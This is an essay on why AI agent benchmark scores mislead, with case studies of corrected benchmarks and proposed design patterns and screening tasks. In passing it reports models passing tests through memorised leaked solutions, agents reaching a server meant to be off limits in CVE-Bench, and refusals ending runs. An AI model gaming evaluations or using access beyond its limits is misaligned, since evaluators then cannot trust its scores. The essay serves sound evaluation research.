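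Evaluators could agree on every event in a set of transcripts and still report different results. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs and fails another 6 only because of malformed calls. Mohl and colleagues' scanner, if it works as intended, reports no tool failures in those six runs. Under Dong and colleagues' rules, all six failure verdicts are correct, so the score stays at 40%. METR's guidelines allow the evaluator to count the six runs as successes, which gives 46%, or to fix the problem and rerun the tasks, which could give anything from 40% to 46%.

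Each rule suits its purpose. Mohl and colleagues were looking for defects in benchmarks, and a tool that rejects an invalid call is not defective. Dong and colleagues wanted to know whether the grading was right, and a task the agent left undone is a failure whatever the reason. METR wants to know what the model could do after a small repair to the software around it.

The six malformed calls are part of the result if the claim is about this agent and scaffold, but a rival explanation for it if the claim is about the model's skill, so more detailed transcripts would not settle the matter. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about token limits. A limit that stops an agent early can invalidate a test of its general ability to carry out cyberattacks. But if the benchmark measures one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the limit is part of what it measures, leaving open how well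 the result applies elsewhere.

Once the evaluator has stated a claim, the transcript can show whether the tool's description gave the correct format, whether the error message explained the mistake, and whether the agent tried to fix it. Sometimes the benchmark itself causes the format error. In a CVE-Bench task, the agent had to upload a stolen file in a JSON format that the instructions described with the placeholder "file_path". It first sent the word "file_path" itself, then reconsidered, sent the file's actual path and passed. One scanner labeled this a clear ambiguity, while the human grader labeled it a potential one.

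Under Mohl and colleagues' rules, an auditor attributes an unclear answer format to the benchmark but a malformed tool call to the agent. A tool's schema can be as unclear as an answer format, so an auditor could blame the agent for a malformed call that resulted from the designer's mistake.

The choice of claim can affect far more runs than the malformed calls do. In Dong and colleagues' sample, invalid arguments and unavailable actions caused at most 6 of the 150 failures, or 2.4 percentage points on a benchmark with a 40% pass rate. Repeating an action that had no effect caused 36 failures, or 14.4 points. A scaffold could compare successive screens and warn the agent that nothing had changed. The claim determines whether that warning is a support or supplies part of the target skill, as it does for METR's standing reminder to check one's work.

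### What would have happened without the obstacle

The best argument for audits is that they find problems nobody thought to list. B4's use of the submission tool to refuse is one example. Kapoor and colleagues found another through log analysis, after they had paid for evaluations with one of tau-bench's official scaffolds. The scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the benchmark, so the team discarded the results. They also found that AssistantBench's instructions required a blank answer when agents could not find the information, while the scaffold's instructions required an answer marked as unsuccessful. As a result, agents sometimes submitted their explanation for not answering as the answer. Each instruction makes sense alone, so a designer who read only the benchmark's instructions would not have noticed the problem.

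Finding an obstacle in a failed run doesn't show that the agent would have passed without it. Kirgis and colleagues audited the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench and found errors in 25. The expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in eight. Excluding these 25 tasks raised the share of tasks an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents.

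These two averages imply that the agents scored about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so the flaws probably blocked many successes. But the 40.0% score on the other 25 tasks would equal the score on a repaired benchmark only if the repaired tasks were as hard as the rest. The repaired benchmark's average could be anywhere from 20%, if agents failed all the repaired tasks, to 70%, if they solved them all.

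The repaired tasks may be harder than the rest, because the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and agents fail hard tasks as well as broken ones. Measuring how much of the difference came from the errors would require running the agents on the repaired tasks.

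## Benchmarks whose scores changed after correction

Some maintainers have corrected a benchmark and then scored agents on it again. Comparing the scores before and after the correction can show how much irrelevant demands had affected them, whereas an audit of failed runs usually gives only a range for this effect.

### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

In late November 2025, the HAL leaderboard team published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, where the agent also has to install the software that a paper's code needs. The team had used CORE-Agent, its standard scaffold for this benchmark. Days later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. After three days of checking, Sayash Kapoor of HAL announced the corrected score in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

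| Stage | Score | Additional demand removed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent scaffold | 42% (19 of 45 tasks) | |
| Claude Code scaffold | 78% (35 of 45 tasks) | Working within an unsuited scaffold |
| Eight tasks regraded, one removed | 95% (two failures left) | Matching tiny decimal differences; guessing an unstated interpretation; downloading a file from a dead address |

The decimal problem came from how the team had set the acceptable answers. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted anything within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run. The standard formula for the interval is the average of the three runs plus or minus about five times their standard deviation. If the runs give 80, 81 and 82, the interval is roughly 76 to 86. But if the code gives 96.124991 every time, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to that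 single number, so 96.12 fails. The most reproducible papers therefore had the strictest grading. The team could have caught this before testing any agent by looking for tasks whose three runs were identical.

Other regraded tasks had vague questions, and the grading program accepted only one of several reasonable readings. The removed task depended on a dataset whose web address had stopped working. When the team built the benchmark, they checked by hand that the paper's results were reproducible, so only a later check could have found the dead link. The two remaining failures involved conflicts between software packages and picking out the relevant results, which are part of what CORE-Bench is meant to test.

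The jump from 42% to 78% is harder to interpret. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives single runs of four models in both scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, so Claude Code may not be the better scaffold for every model. The difference was only four tasks, however, and could be luck. With a larger reasoning budget, Opus 4.1 scored at most 42% in either of HAL's own scaffolds.

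Kapoor did not know why Opus 4.5 gained so much. One guess was that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Another was that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models but hold back stronger ones. The other results don't settle the question, since Sonnet 4 gained almost as much as the newer Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code may also have done part of the task for the model.

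In 2024, METR tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR had access to the model for about a week. In a basic scaffold, o1-preview struggled to use tools and did worse than public models. In an adapted scaffold, where it advised other models, the resulting agent matched the best public model of the time. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limitations, so METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do.

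Kapoor also observed that many grading errors appear only once agents are strong. The best agent scored around 20% when the team built CORE-Bench, and an agent that can't run a paper's code rarely produces a correct answer that the grading program could wrongly reject. The errors lower an agent's score by about 4 points if it can solve a fifth of the eight regraded tasks, and by 18 points if it can solve all eight. Grading errors like these can make strong and weak agents look more alike than they are.

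The 95% score isn't comparable with the others on the leaderboard because the team regraded only Opus 4.5's run in Claude Code. Some of the answers marked wrong in Opus 4.5's CORE-Agent run may also have been correct.

### Terminal-Bench: small average changes and a few large ones

On CORE-Bench, a model initially scored 53 points lower than it did with a better scaffold and fair grading. This case is little evidence of how often this happens, because people publish striking corrections but seldom report rechecks that changed nothing.

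The Terminal-Bench results are less selective, because its maintainers ran 19 agents on the benchmark both before and after a correction. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1 in May 2026. The instructions and tests disagreed in 16 tasks. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since release. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

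The largest gain was about 12 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The pass rates on the 28 repaired tasks imply a much smaller average gain of about 4 points on the whole benchmark, if results on the other 61 tasks stayed the same. Five tasks accounted for most of the change. On one of them, which asks for a single file that works as both C and Python, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers repaired the tests.

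Rankings hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958), although some agents moved by up to three places. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable gave little help to agents that could rarely solve hard tasks.

Some corrections also removed undeserved passes. In the overfull-hbox task, a fault had left the grading program without the correct answer to compare against, and it accepted work it should have rejected. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

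Even these figures don't give a defect rate for benchmarks in general. Users had already filed more than 50 defect reports on Terminal-Bench, so the maintainers had good reason to expect errors. But the benchmark had also gone through extensive human and automated review before release, so a less carefully built one might have more.

When a test requires something that the instructions omit, maintainers can either add the requirement to the instructions or drop it from the test. The AI developer Z.ai added requirements to the instructions in its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test, and argue that stating what the grader checks for can give away part of the solution. An added instruction that does give away part of the solution does not count as a support.

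### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the old set with 74 harder tasks, and version 4.0 followed in August 2026. According to the Terminal-Bench team's notes, version 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour time limit. The team chose its resource limits using Anthropic's calibration method. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Of the eight removed, all the latest models always solved two, models refused to attempt two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

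Removing tasks changes scores even when agents do the same work. If a model had solved 25 of the 74 tasks (34%), removing the two that every model solved would lower its score to 23 of 72 (32%). Removing tasks that models refuse raises scores and eliminates a failure that METR would call spurious, but the benchmark then stops testing the skills those tasks required.

Most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals and replies that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble with length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes timed out. The team had not enabled a higher output limit that might have helped.

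Since these releases, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have indicated how users should handle old results. A change in the first number means the tasks, tools or resources have changed, so users need to rerun the agents. A change in the second means they can regrade the agents' old work with new tests. If only the third number changes, for example after a correction to the documentation, they can reuse the old scores.

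A grading error can be corrected without running the agent again, because it happens after the agent has finished. Since Terminal-Bench 3.0, the agent and the grading program have run in separate containers, and the system saves the agent's files so that a new grading program can check them later. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated grading. Saved files can't show whether the agent would have acted differently with a longer time limit or clearer instructions. Similarly, the CORE-Bench team could regrade eight tasks from the existing answers but had to run the model again to learn what it could do in Claude Code.

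Better checks before release would not have caught every flaw. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, who reviewed tasks for the benchmark, describes the checks for version 3.0. The reference solution had to pass, an agent that did nothing had to fail, and reviewers read the transcripts of trial runs. Bauer then studied the hardest tasks and found that a few still could not be solved as written. In some cases the instructions conflicted with the tests, or the time limit was too short for the work the reference solution assumed.

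### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a corrected version of SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and leaked solutions. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were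 flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5–10% (*SWE-bench Verified*).

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required the solution to be written in one particular way. One test looked for a function named get_annotation, which was not in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

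Models that have memorized leaked solutions can pass tests that check for unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A model with the same programming skill but without that memorized detail would probably have failed. If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from memorization. Better tests alone would not have fixed this, because models would still have memorized the solutions.

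OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. In one task, the instructions specified one space at the start of a line, but the tests required two. Other tests accepted incomplete work.

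An agent can pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so it failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the lower count. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the solution or benefited from a lenient test. An evaluator therefore can't work out from the share of broken tasks how far a score would move after correction, or even whether it would rise.

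## Writing a design pattern before building the tasks

Some of the errors behind these corrections were visible before any agent ran. For example, three engineers missed that a SWE-bench Verified problem left out a function name. With a design pattern, they would have had specific demands to look for, such as having to guess a name.

### What two existing frameworks ask for

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts evidence-centered design to benchmarks for language models. Its framework, Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, has five modules, in which designers define the capabilities they want to measure, collect test items, decide how to prompt or fine-tune the models, choose which items to use, and decide how to score the responses and combine the scores. For each module, designers describe their choices, justify them and support them with evidence. A worksheet turns this into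 20 questions, the first two about what the benchmark is for.

The researchers tried the worksheet on three language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM. The benchmarks' creators had described many of their choices but rarely justified them or gathered evidence that they were sound. HELM's creators, for example, defined accuracy as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics, which does not make clear what those metrics are supposed to measure.

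None of the 20 questions asks for a list of additional skills. The closest one asks whether the method of prompting or adapting suits every model under test, since some models respond badly to certain prompt formats. A designer answering it carefully would probably think of tool-call format, but might not think of memory limits or refusals. A question about additional skills may be missing because Liu and colleagues adapted the third layer of evidence-centered design, the conceptual assessment framework, while designers list those skills in the second layer.

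The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is closer to the problem. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, define a rigorous evaluation by two equivalences:

has the target capability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ passes the grading

They call the first task validity and the second outcome validity. Task validity requires that an agent without the capability can't complete the task, which rules out irrelevant easiness. Read literally, it also requires an agent with the capability to always complete the task. That would rule out irrelevant difficulty too, but hardly any agent task could meet that standard.

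The checklist's ten checks for task validity are more modest. Developers should state the versions of tools, keep outside services available and stop the evaluation if one fails. They should also clear old data between tasks, hide the answers, freeze the environment, verify the answers and the setup, provide an automatic reference solver and investigate odd results from pilot runs. A task that passes all ten checks is solvable, but an agent with the target skill may still fail it because it lacks another skill.

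Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten. They list six problems with measured effects, five of which had inflated scores. On tau-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the right response to an impossible request was to leave the database unchanged. The sixth problem was in OSWorld, where changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points.

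They also decide in advance that failure to follow a stated format is a true failure. That is reasonable for a claim about a whole agent, but METR does not treat such failures as true failures.

The value of a general checklist depends on how well someone inspects the tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave tau-bench full marks on all ten task checks, partly because its paper described manual verification. Kirgis and colleagues later found errors in 25 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. A developer can truthfully tick "verified by hand" even if the people who checked the tasks weren't looking for particular errors.

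### Six places to look for additional skills

The PADI manual offers more specific prompts. Vendlinski and colleagues sort additional skills into six categories taken from universal design, and pair each with task features that can lower the demand. They had students in mind, but each category has a rough counterpart for agents:

| Category | For students | For agents | A possible support |
|---|---|---|---|
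| Perceptual | Seeing or hearing the material | Reading tool output, such as a long log or a chart saved as an image | Provide the same output as text |
| Expressive | Giving a response; handling equipment | Writing valid tool calls; putting the answer where the grader looks | Accept several formats; explain rejected calls |
| Language and symbols | Understanding vocabulary, syntax and symbols | Understanding tool descriptions, units and the wording of the instructions | Add an example call; define the units |
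| Cognitive | Recalling relevant knowledge and processing information | Keeping track of early results in a long history; knowing terms from an unrelated field | Provide a file for notes, or a glossary |
| Executive | Planning and monitoring one's own work | Managing a token or time budget; knowing when to stop | Show the remaining budget |
| Affective | Engaging with a task and persisting | Refusing, giving up early or waiting for a user who isn't there | State that the work is authorized and that no user will reply |

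The last row covers habits that end a run before the agent has tried, and it applies whether or not models have feelings. The UK AI Security Institute's model B4 shows how much these habits can matter.

The first three categories are usually the easiest to handle, since few evaluators want to measure how well an agent reads a chart or places a bracket. Cognitive and executive skills are harder to handle. The manual's supports for executive skills include checklists and prompts to monitor progress. If an agent is supposed to work alone for a day, these supports may provide much of the skill that the evaluation should test.

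The six categories leave out a common source of failure, the test environment. An agent can have every skill a task requires and still fail because its container has too little memory. Students rarely fail an exam because of a problem with the room, so a designer who borrows these categories should add a seventh for the environment.

### An example: reproducing a published result

The pattern below is an invented example for an evaluator who wants to support the claim that a model can reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data.

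The hardest entry to decide is whether the target includes installing the right software. Benchmarks differ on this. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, the agent has to install what it needs. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published methods, and each task runs in a container built from a reproduction that people have verified. Supplying the software suits that aim because the agent's work begins after the method has been reproduced.

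For this claim, installation is part of the target, because someone who downloads a paper's code must get it running before they can reproduce anything. However, conflicts between old packages reveal little about whether a model understands the analysis, and they could dominate the score. An evaluator who cares mainly about understanding should therefore narrow the claim to running and interpreting code in a prepared environment, and supply the container.

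Even when installation is a focal skill, some obstacles to it are irrelevant. Choosing compatible versions is part of the skill, but nobody could install a version that has vanished from the internet since the paper came out. The designer can keep a frozen copy of the package archive, so that the right combination is available but the agent still has to find it.

| Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Someone who can get the code running, choose the right analysis and recognize its output can usually recover the published number |
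| Focal skills | Resolving software dependencies; finding the script and settings behind a result; fixing small faults in the code; identifying the relevant output |
| Additional skills | See the next table |
| Work products | A results file or a final message; the saved commands and their output |
| Observations | The value is correct; the record shows that it came from running the code |
| Accepted answers | Any value within the tolerance described below, in either place, with or without a percent sign |
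| Characteristic features | Real code and data; no prepared software environment; an answer that appears in no file until the code has run |
| Variable features | Number and age of the packages; number of scripts; running time; field of science; output as a table or a chart |

The agent also gets the text of the paper, with the reported values removed. Otherwise it could copy the answer, as agents could from CORE-Bench's plotting code.

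To decide which answers to accept, the designer runs the reference solution several times and computes a prediction interval, as CORE-Bench does, but sets the tolerance to at least half a unit in the last decimal place required. If the answer needs two decimals and the code always gives 96.124991, the grader accepts anything within 0.005 of that number, so 96.12 passes. The tolerance also needs an upper limit. If running the wrong script gives 96.2, a tolerance of 0.1 would wrongly accept it. The designer can find such near misses by running the other scripts in the repository.

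### One treatment for each demand

In *Design Patterns*, Liu and Haertel (2011) say that designers can include an additional skill in the claim or leave it out, in which case it becomes an alternative explanation for poor performance. Together with the manual's advice to minimize demands, support them, and know the test-takers, this suggests five ways to treat a demand: remove it, support it, screen for the skill, measure the skill separately, or include the skill in the claim as focal. Assigning exactly one treatment to each demand forces the designer to decide how to handle it.

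| Demand | Treatment | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Enough memory and time | Remove | Set limits well above what the reference solution needs, and calibrate them with trial runs |
| Packages and data still available | Remove | Keep frozen copies |
| Guessing the number of decimals | Remove | State the precision and use the tolerance above |
| Working out which result the question means | Support | Name the table, row and unit |
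| Reading values off a chart | Support | Make the plotting script also write its values to a text file when it runs |
| Coping with long installation logs | Support | Save each log to a file and show only its last lines |
| Valid tool calls and file edits | Screen for | Use a screening task |
| Terms from the paper's field | Screen for | Ask short questions about them before the test |
| Refusing or stopping to ask for help | Measure separately | Report how often it happens, and the range of scores it allows |
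| Resolving software dependencies | Declare focal | Leave it in and count failures |

Several of these are debatable. A buyer would probably move refusals into the focal skills, since an agent that declines to reproduce a virology paper is no use to a virologist. The table shows that disagreement before anyone has seen a score. It would also help auditors. A row like the last one would have shown GPT-5.4 that CORE-Bench's missing packages were deliberate.

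Vendlinski and colleagues describe how the testing company Pearson planned questions for the GED, a US high-school equivalency exam. Pearson's specialists had writers fill in a form that linked their ideas to a design pattern, and approved the form before anyone wrote the questions. A designer of agent tasks can similarly settle both tables before building any containers.

The next checks don't require a capable agent. Terminal-Bench runs two of them, one with a reference solution and one with an agent that does nothing. A third check gives a model the paper without its code. If the model often passes, the answers are too easy to guess or the model has memorized them.

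### Screening tasks

Evaluators can use a screening task to check whether an agent has enough of an additional skill for the test to keep requiring it. The screening task makes the same incidental demands as the real task but almost none of the target ones.

For this pattern, the agent might get a working script. It has to run the script, find the line labeled "accuracy" in the output, copy the number into the results file and submit. It doesn't have to install anything or choose an analysis. An agent that fails here has trouble with the tools, so its failures on the real tasks may not show that it lacks the skill they test.

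If the agent completes 60 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, because an agent with a true failure rate of 5% would complete all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). Repeating one screening task 60 times on one machine gives weaker evidence, so the tasks and machines should vary.

The length of the screening task matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose each screening run needs one tool call and each real task needs 50. An agent with a 5% failure rate per call would pass the screen about as often as before, but only 8% of its real runs would finish without a failure. So the screening runs should be about as long as the real ones, with 50 trivial calls each. Sixty clean runs then include 3,000 clean calls, enough to put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of fatal errors per call.

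A screen that allows no failures also rejects many usable agents. An agent that fails 2% of the time has only a 30% chance of completing 60 clean runs. Allowing one failure in 93 runs supports the same 5% limit and raises the agent's chance of passing to 44%, but the evaluator has to choose the rule beforehand. With separate screens, three demands could each spoil just under 5% of runs and together spoil almost 15%, so it is better to put all of them into one screening task where possible.

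When an agent fails the screen, the evaluator can improve the scaffold and screen again, or report that the test could not measure the target skill, but shouldn't simply give the agent a low score. When the result is used to judge whether a model crosses a safety threshold, this keeps evaluators from treating a failure caused by a broken interface as evidence that the model is harmless.

Passing a screening task is weaker evidence than failing one, because some skills fail only when the task is demanding. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had trouble with JSON in Fan's experiment but not on Lee and colleagues' easier problems, so a trivial screening task would probably have missed this weakness.

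### Testing whether a support is fair

Supports need their own check, because a change meant to remove an obstacle may also do part of the work the task is meant to test. Research on testing students with disabilities has a method for this. Schools often give these students accommodations, such as extra time or large-type questions. The interaction hypothesis holds that a valid accommodation raises the scores of students who need it but not those of other students. If everyone's scores rise, the accommodation may be giving an unfair advantage to the students who get it.

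Sireci, Li and Scarpati reviewed the evidence for a National Academies committee in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance* (2003). Of the 14 entries in their table of experiments on students with disabilities, six supported the hypothesis, two partly supported it and six did not. They concluded that the hypothesis in its usual form was "on shaky ground," mainly because students without disabilities often gained too, especially from extra time.

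Whether an experiment supports the hypothesis depends on how strictly one interprets the hypothesis. In one study of fourth-grade mathematics and science, packages of accommodations raised the scores of students with disabilities by 0.94 standard deviations on average, and those of other students by 0.44 to 0.55. Sireci and colleagues listed this study as support in their table because students with disabilities gained more, but wrote that the other students' gains undermined the hypothesis. They proposed revising it, and found fairly consistently that extra time helped students with disabilities more than others.

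The corresponding trial for agents has four cells. Screening has shown that model A lacks the additional skill and model B has it. The evaluator runs both models on the real tasks, with and without the support. The interaction is A's gain from the support minus B's gain.

Log trimming is a good candidate, because diagnosing a failed installation is part of the target here. Showing only the last lines of a log might just save space, or it might point the agent to the error. The numbers below are invented. They compare trimming with two more generous kinds of help, for a model A that loses track of its work when logs are long:

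| Change to the scaffold | A without | A with | B without | B with | A's gain minus B's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the last lines of each log | 40% | 58% | 62% | 63% | 17 |
| Summarize each log and name the likely fault | 40% | 60% | 62% | 80% | 2 |
| Supply the correct installation commands | 40% | 95% | 62% | 95% | 22 |

Trimming has the effect a support should have. The summary helps both models about equally, which suggests that it does some of the diagnosis for them. The third change does all the work for the models, yet it produces the largest interaction of the three, because model B started higher and had less room to improve. So for a change to count as a support, A must gain more than B, B's own gain must be small, and B must have room to improve.

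A gain for B doesn't prove that the change does the target work, because B may share some of A's difficulty. In schools, extra time might help everyone because the normal limit is too short for everyone. The results without limits on Terminal-Bench 2 suggest that the same could be true of agents. If B gains, the evaluator would have to read transcripts to see what B did differently.

The trial also needs many runs. With 200 independent runs in each cell, or 800 in all, the 17-point interaction has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is enough to show that trimming helped A more than B. But B's gain of 1 point has a margin of about 9 points, so trimming might be helping B by as much as about 10 points. Narrowing that margin to 3 points would take roughly 2,000 runs per cell. Using the same tasks in every cell reduces the number of runs needed, by an amount that depends on how much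 the tasks differ in difficulty.

Fan's results happen to suit such a trial. Answering in free text instead of JSON raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 36 points but left Claude Sonnet 4.6's almost unchanged, although Sonnet's score could have risen by about 11 points. This is fairly good evidence that free text removed an obstacle rather than helping with the mathematics.

The evaluator should choose models A and B as carefully as the support, using their screening results. Age and general reputation are likely to be poor guides, as GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with line breaks suggests. Predicting which students will benefit from support is similarly hard. In one of the studies Sireci and colleagues reviewed, teachers recommended many more accommodations than their students turned out to need. Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* reports that extra time on a national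 mathematics test helped some students with learning disabilities but not others, depending on how they used their time, so a diagnosis was a poor guide to who would benefit.

### Where the method runs into trouble

A support can pass the trial and still be wrong for the claim. NAGB, the board that sets policy for the main US national school test, published a summary of research concluding that reading a reading test aloud to students is likely to change what the test measures. If the target includes decoding printed words, reading aloud would help poor decoders a great deal and good decoders very little, which is the pattern the interaction hypothesis predicts. The trial can't show whether the missing skill is additional, so the evaluator has to decide that first.

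Implausibly high scores can be a sign that a support helped too much. In data from Kentucky's state tests, students with intellectual disabilities who received accommodations sometimes outscored students without disabilities, which Sireci and colleagues found hard to believe. If a weak model with a support outscores a model that is better at everything else, the evaluator should suspect that the support inflated the weak model's score.

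Some additional skills can't be separated from the skill being tested. An agent that reproduces a result has to remember which versions it has already tried, and it is hard to imagine a long installation that doesn't require this. It is also hard to find two models that differ only in how well they remember their own work. In such cases it is more honest to widen the claim to "can reproduce a result over a long session" than to add a support whose effect nobody can interpret. The evaluator can still vary the length of the session and report how the score changes.

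A single two-by-two trial with 800 runs is larger than the main evaluation it is meant to protect, which takes 225 runs for 45 tasks with five attempts each. Such a trial makes sense only for a support that is both influential and disputed. Screening takes fewer resources because its runs involve no long computations, and much of the remaining work is reading and writing. Liu and Haertel acknowledge that a pattern takes time to create, but argue that it saves effort later because designers can reuse it. The PADI library held more than 160 patterns when they wrote. Reuse helps less when a team builds a benchmark once and abandons it after a year.

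Liu and colleagues similarly concede that their framework's documentation and experiments can be expensive, and that people may treat its questions as a checklist. It is just as easy to fill in a design pattern badly, with entries such as "Tool use: supported" that complete the form but aren't useful to anyone.

These sources also offer little evidence that patterns lead to better scores. The research that Vendlinski and colleagues cite found that patterns gave item writers ideas, reduced repetition and helped them match questions to standards. Those results are useful, but they don't show that patterns reduce irrelevant variance, which would be more important. The arguments for using patterns with agents rest mostly on the kinds of error that evaluators found afterward but could have caught earlier by looking for them.

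Parts of a pattern also go out of date. The claim and the list of demands may stay valid for years, but a screening result applies to one model in one scaffold, so screening needs to be repeated when either changes. Resource limits may need recalibrating when agents start using methods that require more resources, and a task whose answer has leaked needs replacing. The frozen archive in the example protects against packages disappearing, but a task that depends on a live website will need regular checks with the reference solution, because the website can change while the task stays the same, as happened in OSWorld.

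### What to leave to audits

Even the longest list will omit something. Zhu and colleagues drew their checks from experience, existing good practice and errors that others had found. Even with this checklist, they found one flaw in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, only because agents kept succeeding at a particular attack in trial runs. The agents could reach a server meant to be off limits because it was on the same network. Blocking that route lowered their success rates by 10%.

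Designers should spend little time trying to predict unexpected correct answers, because a grader can accept the obvious variants and people can read a sample of the rejected answers later. Designers also cannot anticipate conflicts with a scaffold that somebody else writes next year, most errors that only strong agents reveal, or new ways of cheating. They can partly guard against tools that return wrong data without an error message by testing each tool on known inputs, but an auditor may be the first to notice a fault that occurs only after hours of use.

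The auditor should read passes as well as failures. For this pattern, a pass would be suspicious if the number were correct but there was no record of the code producing it.

The designer can add whatever the audit finds to the pattern as a new demand with a treatment. For B4, the new demand would be refusing through the submission tool. The treatment could be to give agents a separate way to decline a task, so that the software records a refusal once and stops counting it as a wrong answer.
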